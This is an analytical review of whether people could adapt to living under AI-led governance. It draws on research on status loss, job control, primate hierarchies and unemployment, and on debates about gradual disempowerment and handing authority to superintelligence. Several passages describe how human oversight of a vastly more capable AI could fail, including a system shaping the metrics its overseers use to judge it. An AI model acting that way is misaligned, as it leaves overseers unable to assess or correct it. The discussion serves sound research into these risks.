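# Could People Adapt to a Subordinate Status Under AI? What Social Science Knows and Would Need to Find Out

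## What does it mean to live under AI authority, and what would count as adjusting?

People have a subordinate status when another party lastingly ranks above them and makes the decisions that matter most to them. Conscripts and hospital patients know a temporary version of it, and whole peoples have spent generations under rulers they did not choose. The higher-ranking party has always been human, but that may change. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that leaders of the major AI laboratories project superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within years. Today's AI systems mostly advise the humans who make binding public decisions. Superintelligent systems might come to make those decisions themselves, which would be AI-led governance. No population has ever lived that way, but much of the relevant evidence comes from social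 science, because whether people could live well under AI-led governance depends a good deal on how losing rank and influence affects them.

Imagine a 54-year-old man with a badly damaged back who claims disability benefit. An AI system reads his medical file, work record and bank statements, and rejects his claim within an hour. The letter gives reasons, only some of which he understands. He can ask for a review, but a second AI system carries it out, and no clerk, judge or minister can change the decision.

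The AI in this case has authority, a recognised right, here given by law, to make decisions that bind others. It also has power over the man, because it can change what happens to him. Power does not need recognition, so a thief who got into the payments database would have power over the man's income but no authority. The man's dependence varies with his other options. If his wife earns well, the refusal is an irritation, but if he needed the benefit to pay the rent, he may lose his home. His status, the respect and standing he has among others, may not change, or it may fall if his neighbours conclude that he was faking illness.

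Evidence about one of these does not necessarily apply to the others. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) points out that AI systems have been better than humans at chess and Go for many years. This has not given them authority over human players. Similarly, a study of demoted managers is mostly about status, while a study of nursing-home residents is mostly about dependence.

Rank can also rest on dominance or prestige. Dominance is held by force or threat, and people give way because they would suffer for refusing. Prestige is granted freely for skill or knowledge, and can be withdrawn. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White made this distinction in 2001, proposing that people defer to the skilled in exchange for the chance to learn from them. A surgeon with a long waiting list has prestige, a prison guard has dominance, and many superiors have some of each.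 An AI diagnostician whom patients sought out for its record would hold something close to prestige. The AI in the benefits office is harder to classify. Rank that began as prestige becomes much more like dominance once people can no longer leave, and the man cannot take his claim elsewhere. The AI may have been given the job for its skill, but that makes little difference to him.

Having a lower rank is not in itself an injury. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) counts hierarchy among the ordinary cooperative functions of human relationships, alongside care, transaction and mating. For example, a boss may properly give orders to an employee, but not the reverse. The paper leaves open whether people will, or should, extend such norms to an AI.

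### How much authority?

An AI system can take part in the same public decision with very different amounts of authority.

| Role of the AI | What happens to the disability claim |
|---|---|
| Tool | Software checks the man's income against a fixed limit; an official decides |
| Adviser | The AI recommends refusal; an official weighs the recommendation and decides |
| Decision-maker with a human veto | The AI refuses, and the refusal stands unless an official overturns it |
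| Decision-maker without a human veto | The AI refuses, and the refusal stands |

*The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (2025) gives automated tax processing as an example of a tool, with software applying predefined rules to standardised inputs under direct supervision. COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is a well-known example of an adviser. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score at sentencing but not to let it determine the sentence, and required that they be warned about its limits.

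Rost thinks this line between advising and deciding holds only while the gap in ability is modest, because judges can then still judge for themselves. With COMPAS the gap may not have existed. Research Rost cites found the program no better than untrained volunteers with minimal information, so a judge who ignored it lost little by doing so. If an adviser were right far more often than the judge, anyone who overruled it would have to explain, each time things went badly, why they had thought they knew better, and most would probably stop overruling it. Even ordinary advice affects outcomes. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) cites a study in which diagnostic accuracy fell when the advice was wrong, whether participants believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

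A veto has a similar weakness. Democracies are used to giving binding powers to bodies that know more than they do, so Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in administrative law, which deals with agencies that are more expert than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them, and that may drift from their original goals. Such an arrangement can work with a central bank, because legislators can see whether inflation hit the target, make the governor testify, and eventually appoint someone else. Rost argues that these checks normally compensate for one another (a secretive bank can still face a hostile committee), but that they would all fail at once against a vastly more capable system, because each needs overseers who can assess the work independently.

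That seems too gloomy for a benefits office. A charity can count the refused claimants who turn up at food banks without understanding the AI's reasoning. The argument is stronger where results take decades to appear, or where the system can anticipate and shape the figures its overseers use to assess it, a danger Rost also raises. In both kinds of case, the law doesn't reliably show where a system sits on the scale. If officials never dare to use their veto, or cannot tell when they should, the man with the ruined back is no better off than if they had no veto.

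### Two routes up the scale

A country could reach the top of the scale without deciding to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, without any single seizure of power. The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because institutions need them as workers, as taxpayers and as soldiers who might refuse an order. For over a century, about 60 per cent of US GDP has gone to paying for labour.

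If AI does the work, a government needs its citizens less. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or to fear them, and ordinary people may find it much harder to challenge laws that machines draft and interpret. This can happen without anyone wanting it. Firms hand decisions to AI because those that insist on close human oversight fall behind their competitors, and states do it for much the same reason. The closest real-world parallel that Kulveit and colleagues offer is the rentier state, whose government is funded by oil or similar income and so depends less on its population. The analogy is fair but loose, since an oil state still needs human police.

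Disempowerment can be relative, where people stay prosperous while their influence dwindles, or absolute, where they struggle to meet basic needs. The question of adjustment is mainly about the relative form, since there is little to ask about whether people would get used to lacking basic needs.

The other route is handover, the deliberate transfer of final authority over human affairs to AI. It became publicly disputed in late 2026. On 11 November, *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) described a common and ostensibly optimistic vision in San Francisco's AI world, in which humanity cedes control of its future to a godlike AI and lives on in comfort. Two weeks later, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some staff at Anthropic, a leading AI company, thought humanity would and in many cases should hand authority to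 superintelligent systems, and that executives elsewhere were objecting.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea the same day, writing on X that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argued on 4 December that the companies had no better plan and that the only real alternative he knew of was not to build superintelligence.

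Amodei also complained that the reporting had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task from start to finish, such as designing a cancer drug. The distinction is useful, because designing a drug takes skill but gives the designer no authority over anybody. But some tasks do involve authority over people, such as deciding which patient gets a scarce liver, and Mills quotes an earlier interview in which Amodei said that people would want to turn things over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases".

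How people come under AI authority affects how researchers can measure their response. A handover has a date, so researchers could interview people before and after it. During gradual disempowerment, which has no such date, people would compare their position each year with the year before, see a slight change, and possibly never notice a loss that would have been obvious to their grandparents.

### Five tests of adjustment

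Two people who agree that a population "would adjust" may mean quite different things by it. Five tests keep the meanings apart.

One test of adjustment is whether well-being recovers, with life satisfaction and mental health returning towards their earlier levels after the change. Another is everyday functioning, or whether people still look after their children, learn things, keep up friendships and find something to do with the day. Psychologists would ordinarily count recovery on these two tests as adaptation. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* sets a stricter standard, defining resilience as an ability to absorb a disruption and get back to working well "while preserving core purposes and values". That last condition is harder to meet, because people can function well in the service of purposes they would once have found empty.

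Accepting the authority as legitimate is a separate matter. Legitimacy here means the belief that an authority is entitled to decide and ought to be obeyed. The man who was refused his benefit may comply simply because he has no choice. He would then fail this test, even though his behavior would look the same as that of someone who passes it. Believing that an authority is entitled to rule also doesn't prove that it is. Rost draws on the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer from someone's superior knowledge that they have a right to rule. A survey can find out whether people believe an AI has that right, but not whether they are correct.

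Social peace means the absence of riots, sabotage and mass refusal to comply. It is the easiest of the five to observe but also the easiest to misread, because either contentment or force can produce it. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, an AI-run security service predicts unrest and prevents it, so social peace would be very weak evidence of what people thought.

The fifth test is whether people can still contest or reverse the arrangement. Unlike the others, it concerns institutions and skills, so questionnaires about people's feelings cannot settle it. It is based on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's view, as Rost summarises it, that people are unfree when someone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if that person is kind and never uses it. Rost gives ancient Rome as an example of passing the test. The Senate could appoint a dictator in an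 emergency for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the post, ended the crisis within sixteen days and resigned, and Rome had other people ready to govern. After thirty years of AI administration, a country might keep the legal right to take the work back but have nobody left who could assess a claim. Kulveit and colleagues expect something like this, because people and firms have little reason to invest in skills that AI will soon make redundant.

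It is safer to measure a population's contentment separately from its ability to change its government, because a population can have much of one and little of the other. Some might argue that a contented population has adjusted completely even if it could never change its government. Whether contentment is enough is a question of values.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a state in which AI has replaced human labour across administration, policing and justice. Crime and petty corruption have fallen, and public services work better than before. Elections continue and politicians nominally decide, but they rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Suppose the claimant's town has been in that state for twenty years. Depression is no more common than before, children finish school, most residents tell pollsters that the system is fair and has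 every right to decide, and nobody can remember the last demonstration. The town passes four tests. Then the system lowers payments for back injuries. A few hundred people organise against the change and discover that no minister can alter it and nobody on the council understands how the system arrived at it. The town had already been failing the fifth test for years, but nobody had had a reason to notice.

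The reverse is also possible. People in another town might be miserable about the AI, march against it every month and deny that it has any right to rule them, while their parliament can switch it off by a simple majority. That town would fail on well-being, legitimacy and peace but pass on reversibility. According to Mills, Elon Musk expects superintelligence to leave the human race "like pet Labradors", which do very well on well-being if they are well kept but cannot contest anything.

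### What has to stand in for direct evidence

There is no established field of research on whether human populations could adjust to AI rule. Rost reports that no established literature directly addresses even a limited governing role for a superintelligence. That gap is in theories of government, which are much more developed than research on how the governed would cope. *The human biological advantage over AI* says it would be prudent to consider how human psychology and society would change if humans were no longer the smartest known entities, but this is a call for research and comes with no findings. Earp and colleagues come closer because they are interested in hierarchy. However, they consider one person and one AI in a role such as tutor or assistant, and they say that researchers have not yet systematically studied the potential harms of even those relationships.

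The evidence therefore has to come from other situations. It covers people who lost rank or work, people who spent years in institutions that ran their days, peoples who lost self-rule, and groups that lost a dominant position over others. Experimenters have also studied when people accept a lower place and how much they mind having no say. Players whom AI has overtaken at their own games are closer to the subject, as are workers under algorithmic management, the use of software to assign their work and to monitor, rate or discipline them.

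Most of these cases involve human superiors, who grew old, quarrelled among themselves and needed their subjects' labour. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need eventually brought down systems that failed to support basic human needs. A people who fared reasonably well under an earlier subordination may therefore have done so partly because they had leverage that people under AI would not have. Workers under algorithmic management are supervised by software, but they can quit, though they lose something by doing so, and they live in countries that humans still run. Researchers can survey people about AI rule directly, but only people who have never lived under it.

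## What happens to people who lose status?

People who lose status usually lose something else at the same time. A sacked manager loses a salary as well as colleagues' respect, so it is hard to tell which loss caused the harm. *Falling From Great (And Not So Great) Heights* (Marr and Thau, 2014) studied people in American professional baseball who had lost others' respect but kept their jobs.

When a player and his club cannot agree on his salary, each can propose a figure and have an arbitrator choose one. Fradera (2014), in *Star performers suffer more than most from a loss in status*, explains that clubs often make their case by attacking the player's health, temperament and team spirit. A player who loses has therefore often heard his own employer criticize him and seen a neutral party side with it.

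Marr and Thau used baseball arbitrations between 1974 and 2011, leaving out pitchers because their performance is measured differently. Fradera puts the sample at 186 cases, while Government Executive's *What Top Executives Can Learn From Career Setbacks in Major League Baseball* (2014) counts 199 players. Marr and Thau classed players as high-status based on All-Star selections and awards. In the year after losing, high-status players reached base less often and hit with less power, while lower-status players batted much as before.

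Star players tend to do worse after an exceptional season whether or not they lose arbitration, so the researchers controlled for past performance. But players who lose arbitration also lose money, and arbitrators do not pick losers at random. Two experiments with university students avoided both problems. The students worked in small groups and then did a task alone, such as thinking of adjectives for the taste of a chocolate chip cookie. The researchers used rigged feedback to give some students high standing in their group and others low standing. Before the solo task, they told some students that their teammates now thought less of them. High-status students who heard this did worse than high-status students who kept their standing, and worse than low-status students who had lost a similar amount of standing.

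Marr and Thau's explanation is that people with high status build more of their identity on it. Losing it threatens their sense of who they are, and the worry takes up attention they need for the next task. In the second experiment, some of the students who had lost status first did a self-affirmation exercise, which reminds people of something else they value about themselves or their lives. Their performance recovered although their rank did not, as the explanation predicts. But the rank they lost had come from rigged feedback earlier in the same session, and they can hardly have built an identity on it in that time, which fits the explanation less well.

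Losing status may also lead to further losses. In her doctoral thesis, *Slipping down the ladder* (Carson Marr, 2012), Marr found that high-status people who lost status gave up sooner on tasks and were less willing to work to regain it. Onlookers who saw them struggle began to doubt that they had deserved their original rank.

*The Cost of Status Enhancement* found no such slump. It followed members of task groups over a quarter, and those who lost status performed as well as those who stayed at the top. Those who gained status did worse than expected, apparently because they put effort into gaining it that could have gone into the work. The findings may differ because the ballplayers and students learned of their loss from a single judgment, while the group members lost status gradually over weeks. If so, a handover might be harder on people than gradual disempowerment, but neither study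 compared sudden and gradual losses.

For *Conflicted About Coworkers*, Marr, Lemay and Park surveyed working adults every week. After a week in which people lost status, those with more supportive coworkers disengaged from their work more. Two experiments suggested that this happened because the support came from the same people who now thought less of them, which left them anxious, hurt and ambivalent about their relationships with those coworkers. Government Executive reports that Marr advises people to think about relationships outside work. Under AI rule, the people offering support would usually have lost status too and would not have caused anyone else's loss, so their support might help more than it does in an office.

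### Low rank over a lifetime

To find out whether people's lives get worse after they lose status, researchers have to follow them for years, because a bad season or a poor score on a word task can't show this. They also need a measure of status that works for everyone. Most use income, education or occupation. The MacArthur ladder, which the psychologist Nancy Adler and colleagues introduced in 2000, measures subjective status instead. People see a drawing of a ladder with ten rungs, where the top stands for those with the most money, the most education and the most respected jobs, and the bottom for those with the least. They then mark the rung where they think they stand. In a second version, they mark where they stand in their own community.

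The ladder can measure respect that income doesn't capture, but it compares people only with other people. If AI came to outrank everyone, someone who had always chosen the sixth rung could truthfully choose it again, and her answer wouldn't show the change.

*A Review of the Relationship between Socioeconomic Status Change and Health* (Barakat and Konstantinidis, 2023) covers 11 studies that tracked changes in people's status over at least ten years. People who had always had high status were the healthiest, followed by those who had risen. Results were mixed on whether people who had fallen were less healthy than those who had always had low status. In Scotland, people who started high and spent the rest of their lives lower had the highest allostatic load, a composite measure of wear and tear on the body. In North Carolina, people who had fallen from the middle to the bottom reported slightly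 more arthritis than those who had always been at the bottom, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

A Brazilian study of 3,701 people born in 1982 found a clearer ordering for mental health. By the age of 30, 9.6 per cent of those who had never been poor had a mental disorder, compared with 12.4 per cent of those who had escaped poverty, 19.0 per cent of those who had fallen into it and 22.4 per cent of those who had always been poor. This counts against the idea that people simply get used to a low position, since the last group had never known another. But these people were short of money as well as low in rank, and getting used to poverty would not relieve that shortage.

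### Whitehall and the question of control

The effects of rank are easier to separate from those of poverty among British civil servants. They shared an employer and the National Health Service, and even the clerks had steady white-collar jobs. The Whitehall II study began in 1985 with 10,308 of them, aged 35 to 55 and working in London offices. *Social inequalities in multimorbidity, frailty, disability, and transitions to mortality* (Dugravot, Fayosse and colleagues, 2019) followed 6,425 of them from about age 50 for a median of nearly 24 years. People in the lowest grades died at 1.57 times the rate of people in the highest, and became frail at about twice the rate. Education did not clearly predict mortality.

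The researchers who ran Whitehall II attributed the gradient mainly to working conditions, especially how little control people in the lower grades had over their work. In Steptoe, Hamer and colleagues (2010), *Socioeconomic Status and Subclinical Coronary Disease in the Whitehall II Epidemiological Study*, job-control scores averaged 69 out of 100 in the top grades and 51 in the bottom ones. Job control is directly relevant to AI rule because a population under AI-led governance would have little control over many decisions that matter to it.

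Whether this harms the heart is much less certain. Steptoe and colleagues scanned the coronary arteries of 528 participants who had no sign of heart disease. Calcium deposits were no more common in the lower grades, but among people who had them, they were more than twice as heavy in the lower grades as in the higher. Adjusting for job control, smoking, blood pressure and many other factors barely changed that difference, so something else must explain most of it.

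Bonde, Skaaby and colleagues (2026), in *The demands–control–support work stress model and risk of ischemic heart disease*, pooled the best studies from several countries. Workers with low job control had a 10 per cent higher risk of heart disease, and those with job strain, which means high demands combined with low control, had a 14 per cent higher risk. The increase for job strain was 18 per cent where workers rated their own jobs, but only 6 per cent, not statistically distinguishable from zero, where researchers assigned each occupation a standard score. One possible reason is that unhappy or unwell people describe their jobs more harshly. Bonde and colleagues conclude that any true effect is small at most. Their review covers only heart disease, so a lack of control could still make people miserable.

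Poor health may also cause low rank. *The Long Reach of Childhood Health and Circumstance* (Case and Paxson, 2010) tested this with the Whitehall II data. Civil servants one grade higher were 7 percentage points more likely to report excellent or very good health. When the analysis included the grade each person would hold several years later, the link between health and current grade disappeared. A future promotion can hardly improve anyone's health today, so the likelier explanation is that healthy people get promoted. In comparisons of the same person over time, changes in health predicted later changes in grade, but changes in grade did not predict later health. People who had spent more than four weeks in hospital as children also entered the service at lower grades.

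This objection is serious, but it relies on people's ratings of their own health, and effects that build up over thirty years might not show within a few years. *The reciprocal relationship between material factors and health in the life course*, which draws on surveys of older people in England and elsewhere in Europe, found that health and material circumstances affected each other about equally up to adulthood. From then until old age, circumstances affected health much more than health affected circumstances. However, this finding concerns material circumstances, which do not include being outranked.

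Case and Paxson also mention in passing that Whitehall rarely demoted anyone. The best-known study of rank and health therefore provides a good deal of evidence about people who stayed in low ranks or rose, but almost none about people who fell.

### Monkeys whose rank researchers choose

Researchers cannot ethically assign people to years of low rank, but they can do something close to it with female rhesus macaques, which form strict hierarchies that can last for years. When researchers build a new group by adding unfamiliar females one at a time, early arrivals usually outrank later ones, so the researchers can influence each animal's rank by choosing when she enters.

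Barroso-Batista, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive immune responses to vaccination reflect social status at first exposure*, did this with 47 females in ten groups of three to five. Lower-ranking females received more aggression, and high-ranking females spent more time grooming. Once the groups had settled, the researchers gave every animal a human influenza vaccine; none had been exposed to influenza before. Four weeks later, females in the top quarter of the ranking had an antibody response about 50 per cent stronger than those in the bottom quarter. A second test, which measures whether the antibodies block the virus's ability to clump blood cells, found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

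After about a year, the researchers regrouped the monkeys so that their new ranks were unrelated to their old ones, then gave them a booster. Rank at the time of the first dose still predicted how strongly a monkey responded to the booster, but new rank did not significantly predict it. Monkeys who had been at the bottom for the first dose tended to respond less strongly to the booster, even if they had risen since.

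The method does not fully resolve Case and Paxson's objection. Order of entry explained only about a quarter of the variation in rank, so sturdier monkeys might have both reached higher ranks and responded better to the vaccine.

The findings are more mixed for macaques born to low rank. *Effects of Lifelong Low Social Status on Inflammatory Markers* (Sanchez, Love and colleagues, 2026) followed 27 females from infancy to age nine or ten. Dominant and subordinate animals had similar levels of the stress hormone cortisol at every age. Differences appeared only when the researchers exposed adult blood samples to a bacterial toxin. Subordinates' cells then released more of three immune signalling proteins, less of a fourth, and similar amounts of two others. Nobody knows whether these differences make the animals ill.

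When people say that low rank is stressful, they usually have cortisol in mind, but the findings on cortisol are inconsistent. Sanchez and colleagues cite studies of adult female macaques that found higher cortisol in subordinates, lower cortisol in subordinates, and no difference. The pattern also varies between species. *Social correlates of the dominance rank and long-term cortisol levels* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2016) reports that subordinates have higher levels among male olive baboons, but dominants do among cotton-top tamarins.

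Feng and colleagues tried to explain the variation by measuring cortisol in the hair of 24 male macaques, which reflects months of stress. Low rank was associated with high cortisol in the 11 adults but not in the 13 adolescents. The adults had stricter hierarchies, and their subordinates suffered more severe attacks than their dominants did. Severe attacks, but not mild aggression, were associated with high cortisol in the adults. All the animals had continuous access to food and water, so hunger cannot explain the difference. The study is only weak evidence that being attacked is stressful and being outranked is not, because the sample was tiny and the same team had found nearly the reverse in females, with rank and cortisol unrelated in strict groups and related in looser ones.

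In humans, high status usually goes with low cortisol. *Minimally invasive biomarkers in human and non‐human primate evolutionary biology* lists examples from villages in Dominica, Papua New Guinea and Bolivia, but notes that the link was absent among hunter-gatherer women in Tanzania, whose society is relatively egalitarian. Cortisol reactions to stress can show the opposite pattern. *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm* reports that, among students and army recruits, those with higher status had a stronger cortisol reaction to a stressful test.

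### Secure and insecure rank

That last result makes more sense if high rank protects people only while they feel sure of keeping it. The psychologists Erik Knight and Pranjal Mehta tested this idea, called the hierarchy instability hypothesis, in an experiment published in 2017. They told 118 students that each would work on a puzzle as either a "manager", who would direct the work and help decide how to split a bonus, or a "builder", who would follow orders. The roles were assigned at random, but the students believed they were based on leadership skills. Each student then had to give a speech as if applying for a job and do mental arithmetic in front of a panel. The researchers had told half of them that their performance might change their role, and the other half that their role was fixed.

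Managers with fixed roles stayed fairly calm, and their cortisol was falling 40 minutes after the test. Cortisol rose more sharply in managers who might lose the role, and it was still above its starting level. Having a fixed role made no difference to builders' cortisol. Managers felt more in control than builders, but only when their role was fixed.

Observers who did not know the speakers' roles also rated the speeches. Managers outperformed builders when the roles were fixed, but the gap disappeared when the roles could change, mainly because builders did better when they had a chance of rising. A settled hierarchy was therefore easier on the people at the top and worse for those at the bottom. The experiment lasted only one session, and a burst of cortisol before a difficult speech is healthy enough. Still, it suggests that under AI rule, the years of transition might be hardest on people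 with rank to lose. Once the arrangement was permanent, everyone would be in the same position as the builders whose roles were fixed.

### If everyone fell together

In all of these studies, subordinates ranked below members of their own species, and most of the people who lost status did so while others around them kept theirs. An AI that outranked every human would reproduce some of the harmful conditions and remove others.

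Aggression is the best-supported cause of the effects of low status in macaques, and it is the cause an AI would have the least reason to reproduce. Dominant monkeys threaten subordinates partly because a subordinate might displace them. An AI that nobody could displace would gain nothing by bullying people, though it might still use force against those who resisted.

Whether people who lose status under AI also face scarcity would depend on policy. Much of the research on downward mobility measures loss of income, so it has little bearing on a population that stays prosperous while it loses influence. But it is highly relevant to people who can't afford to lose income, such as a man with a badly injured back who is refused the benefit he needed to pay his rent. Losing paid work would also cause harms beyond the loss of income.

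People's rank under AI would be very stable, because they would neither expect to overtake the AI nor compete with one another for its position. Their treatment might be much less predictable. A clerk learns over the years what annoys a particular boss, but an AI system could change its rules overnight, for reasons few people could follow. Knight and Mehta varied whether people might change places, so their results cannot show what it is like to have a permanent superior whose decisions are hard to foresee.

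A universal fall in status would differ from the cases researchers have studied mainly in how people compare with their peers. Marr and Thau's students did badly after learning that their teammates thought less of them. If everyone ranked below the AI, teammates would have no reason to think less of any one person. *The Health Consequences of Social Mobility in Contemporary China* describes another risk, that people who change class quickly may be cut off from both their old class and their new one. People who fell together would keep each other's company. They would also keep their local hierarchies, such as their standing in sport. *The relative importance of family socioeconomic status and school-based peer hierarchies* found that school pupils' standing with peers and standing in sport each had its own relationship with cortisol, whatever their family's social position.

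The kind of inferiority people feel may also matter. PsyPost's *Your social status has a surprising influence on your biological stress responses* describes a pooled analysis of experiments in which researchers manipulated status. Making people feel low in socioeconomic status affected their stress responses more than making them feel they had performed badly, possibly because income and education are closer to their sense of worth. By that reasoning, people could probably tolerate an AI that was better at their work more easily than one whose decisions marked them as a lower class.

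But people would fall by different amounts. If an AI took over a judge's rulings, she would lose most of what had set her apart from her neighbours, while the courtroom's cleaner would lose very little. On the MacArthur ladder, the judge might drop three rungs and the cleaner might even go up one. Marr and Thau's results suggest that the loss would hurt the judge more.

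## Do people get used to losing their work?

If an AI took over a judge's rulings, she would lose her work as well as her rank. She might expect the loss to stop hurting after a while, an idea psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed in 1971 that good and bad events change people's well-being only temporarily before it returns to a baseline. Later researchers added that the baseline varies with personality and is above neutral for most people. If the treadmill worked for every kind of loss, a population that lost its work to AI would recover its well-being whatever else happened to it.

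### Following the same people for twenty years

Researchers can't test this by comparing people who lost their jobs last month with people who lost them five years ago. Unhappy people are more likely to become unemployed in the first place, and cheerful ones may find new jobs sooner. Panel surveys, which interview the same people every year, get round the problem by allowing researchers to compare each person with himself or herself. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, did this with twenty waves of a West German panel, using about 130,000 yearly interviews with people aged 16 to 60. Their equation for unemployment was:

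LSᵢₜ = aᵢ + bXᵢₜ + θ₀U₀ᵢₜ + θ₁U₁ᵢₜ + … + θ₅U₅ᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

LSᵢₜ is the life satisfaction of person i in year t, on a scale from 0 to 10. aᵢ is that person's usual level, included so that lasting differences in temperament aren't mistaken for effects of unemployment. Xᵢₜ covers other things that may change, such as income, health and marriage, and eᵢₜ is what the equation doesn't explain. U₀ equals 1 if the person has been unemployed for less than a year and 0 otherwise. U₁ does the same for the second year, and so on up to U₅, which covers five years or more. Each θ is the estimated effect on life satisfaction of having been unemployed for that long.

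If people did not adapt at all, the six θs would be about equally negative. If they adapted partially, the later θs would be closer to zero, and if they adapted fully, the later θs would be indistinguishable from zero. Economists call this design an event study. A second equation, with terms for the years before the event, shows whether people's satisfaction changes in advance.

Clark and colleagues could not reject full adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child or being laid off, but they could reject it for unemployment. Widowhood lowered life satisfaction by about a point in the first year, more than any other event, but by the third year they could no longer detect an effect.

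| Time unemployed | Men: effect | Men: observations | Women: effect | Women: observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | −0.76 | 1,089 | −0.53 | 1,017 |
| 1–2 years | −0.78 | 337 | −0.34 | 333 |
| 2–3 years | −0.59 | 164 | −0.34 | 138 |
| 3–4 years | −0.67 | 78 | −0.49 | 72 |
| 4–5 years | −0.85 | 39 | −0.34 (not significant) | 27 |
| 5 years or more | −0.52 | 70 | −0.15 (not significant) | 33 |

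The comparison group is people outside the labour force, such as students and early retirees. Men with jobs scored 0.23 higher than this group, so the gap between employed and unemployed men was about one point in the first year. The equation holds income constant, so the lost wage does not explain the gap.

The figures for long spells are uncertain. For men unemployed for five years or more, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to −0.9, which is consistent with a good deal of adaptation or with none. Women may adapt after about four years, as Clark and colleagues concluded, but 33 observations are too few to be sure. The table may also exaggerate adaptation. *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) found that the people whose well-being fell most when they became unemployed were less likely to stay unemployed. Those still out of work after five years had therefore probably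 suffered less to begin with.

Being laid off lowered men's satisfaction by 0.25 in the first year, beyond the effect of their current employment status, but this additional effect was gone by the third year. People seem to recover from the layoff itself, even though they don't seem to get used to having no job. Men's satisfaction was also lower than usual up to four years before they became unemployed, so a survey that took its baseline just before the job loss would set it too low and make any recovery look more complete than it was.

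*Back to baseline in Britain* (2013) repeated the analysis with eighteen waves of British data. People adapted rapidly and completely to marriage, divorce, the birth of a child and widowhood, but not to unemployment. The results were much the same when a twelve-item scale of psychological functioning replaced the single question about life satisfaction.

### What the mill had supplied

The best-known explanation for why work should be different began in Marienthal, a village near Vienna that depended on one textile mill. The mill closed in 1929 and 1930, leaving most families with nobody in work. From late 1931, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld, Hans Zeisel and their colleagues studied the village. They collected daily diaries and records of what people ate, and timed how fast people walked down the main street. The villagers had more time to read, and the library had stopped charging, but loans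 fell by about half. Many men could hardly account for their mornings. Women, who still had households to run, kept more of a timetable.

Jahoda later argued that a job gives people five things besides pay. It divides up the day, brings them into contact with people outside the family, involves them in purposes larger than their own, gives them status and identity, and requires them to be active. If she was right, replacing everyone's wages would not make up for losing all paid work to AI, because people would lose the other five things too.

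Marienthal cannot establish this by itself, because its people were extremely poor. Relief payments were much lower than the old wages and eventually ran out, and hunger may well explain why people walked slowly and lost interest in novels. Also, not every job provides Jahoda's five things. *Staying Down with the Joneses* (Howley and Knight, 2021) cites Australian research in which people in the worst jobs, with little autonomy, low security and unfair pay, had no better mental health than unemployed people.

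### Retiring from unemployment

A better test would change only one of the five. Retirement comes close to doing this for people who are already unemployed. When they retire, they have as little scheduled as before, they see the same people, and their income is usually similar, but nobody expects them to have a job any more.

In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) used the German panel to follow 696 people aged 50 or over who retired after at least two years of unemployment. Their average life satisfaction rose from 6.12 to 6.47, while that of some 2,100 people who retired from jobs barely changed, from 7.17 to 7.16. After adjustment for changes in health, income and other circumstances, men with no earlier history of unemployment gained 0.41 points more than comparable men who retired from work. Women with no such history gained almost nothing extra, although women who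 had been unemployed before did benefit. The version published in 2014 also reports a substantial rise. Further checks by Hetschko and colleagues found a larger gain where retirement was imposed from outside, which makes it less likely that people chose to retire when their lives were improving.

Most of Jahoda's list doesn't explain these findings well. Unemployed people became more satisfied when they retired, even though retirement gave them no timetable, colleagues or shared purpose. People who retired from jobs lost all three and were, on average, as satisfied as before. Hetschko and colleagues also describe research on how people feel during the day. The long-term unemployed felt sadder than employed people when doing similar things, but they spent more of the day on things they enjoyed, and these differences roughly cancelled out. They still judged their lives as a whole to be much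 worse than employed people did.

Only the explanations based on status and identity fit the evidence well. Hetschko and colleagues argue that people of working age are expected to have a job, that the unemployed keep failing to meet this social norm, and that retirement releases them from it. In their 2011 paper, they call this failure "solely responsible" for the lasting loss of well-being. A later summary on the economics site VoxEU more cautiously attributes "the major portion" of the long-term psychological harm to lost identity.

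The cautious version is easier to defend. A pension is more secure than unemployment benefit, and it ends a person's dealings with the job centre. The people in the study were also about sixty, and having no timetable may matter much more to someone of twenty-five. Retirement also may not free people completely from the norm to work. Howley and Knight cite a study of 45 countries in which a strong norm to work was linked to lower well-being among retirees and among disabled men without jobs, but not among the unemployed, which is nearly the reverse of what the theory predicts.

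Hetschko and colleagues offer an explanation for why people recover from widowhood but not from unemployment. The bereaved eventually revise what they want from life because a death is final. Unemployed people might still find work next month, so they keep wanting it: "it is hope that keeps them unhappy while unemployed". In Knight and Mehta's experiment, students in the lower role gave better speeches when they had a chance of rising. Hope may increase effort but reduce contentment. If so, a permanent loss of work could be easier to live with than a long, uncertain one, but could also lead people to give up.

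### Does unemployment hurt less where it is common?

If much of the harm of unemployment comes from breaking the norm to work, unemployment should hurt less where it is common. In seven waves of British data, Clark found that unemployed people had higher well-being when more people in their region or household were also unemployed. The pattern was far stronger for men. The usual explanation for this social norm effect is that the jobless lose less respect where joblessness is ordinary, and find it easier to blame the economy instead of themselves.

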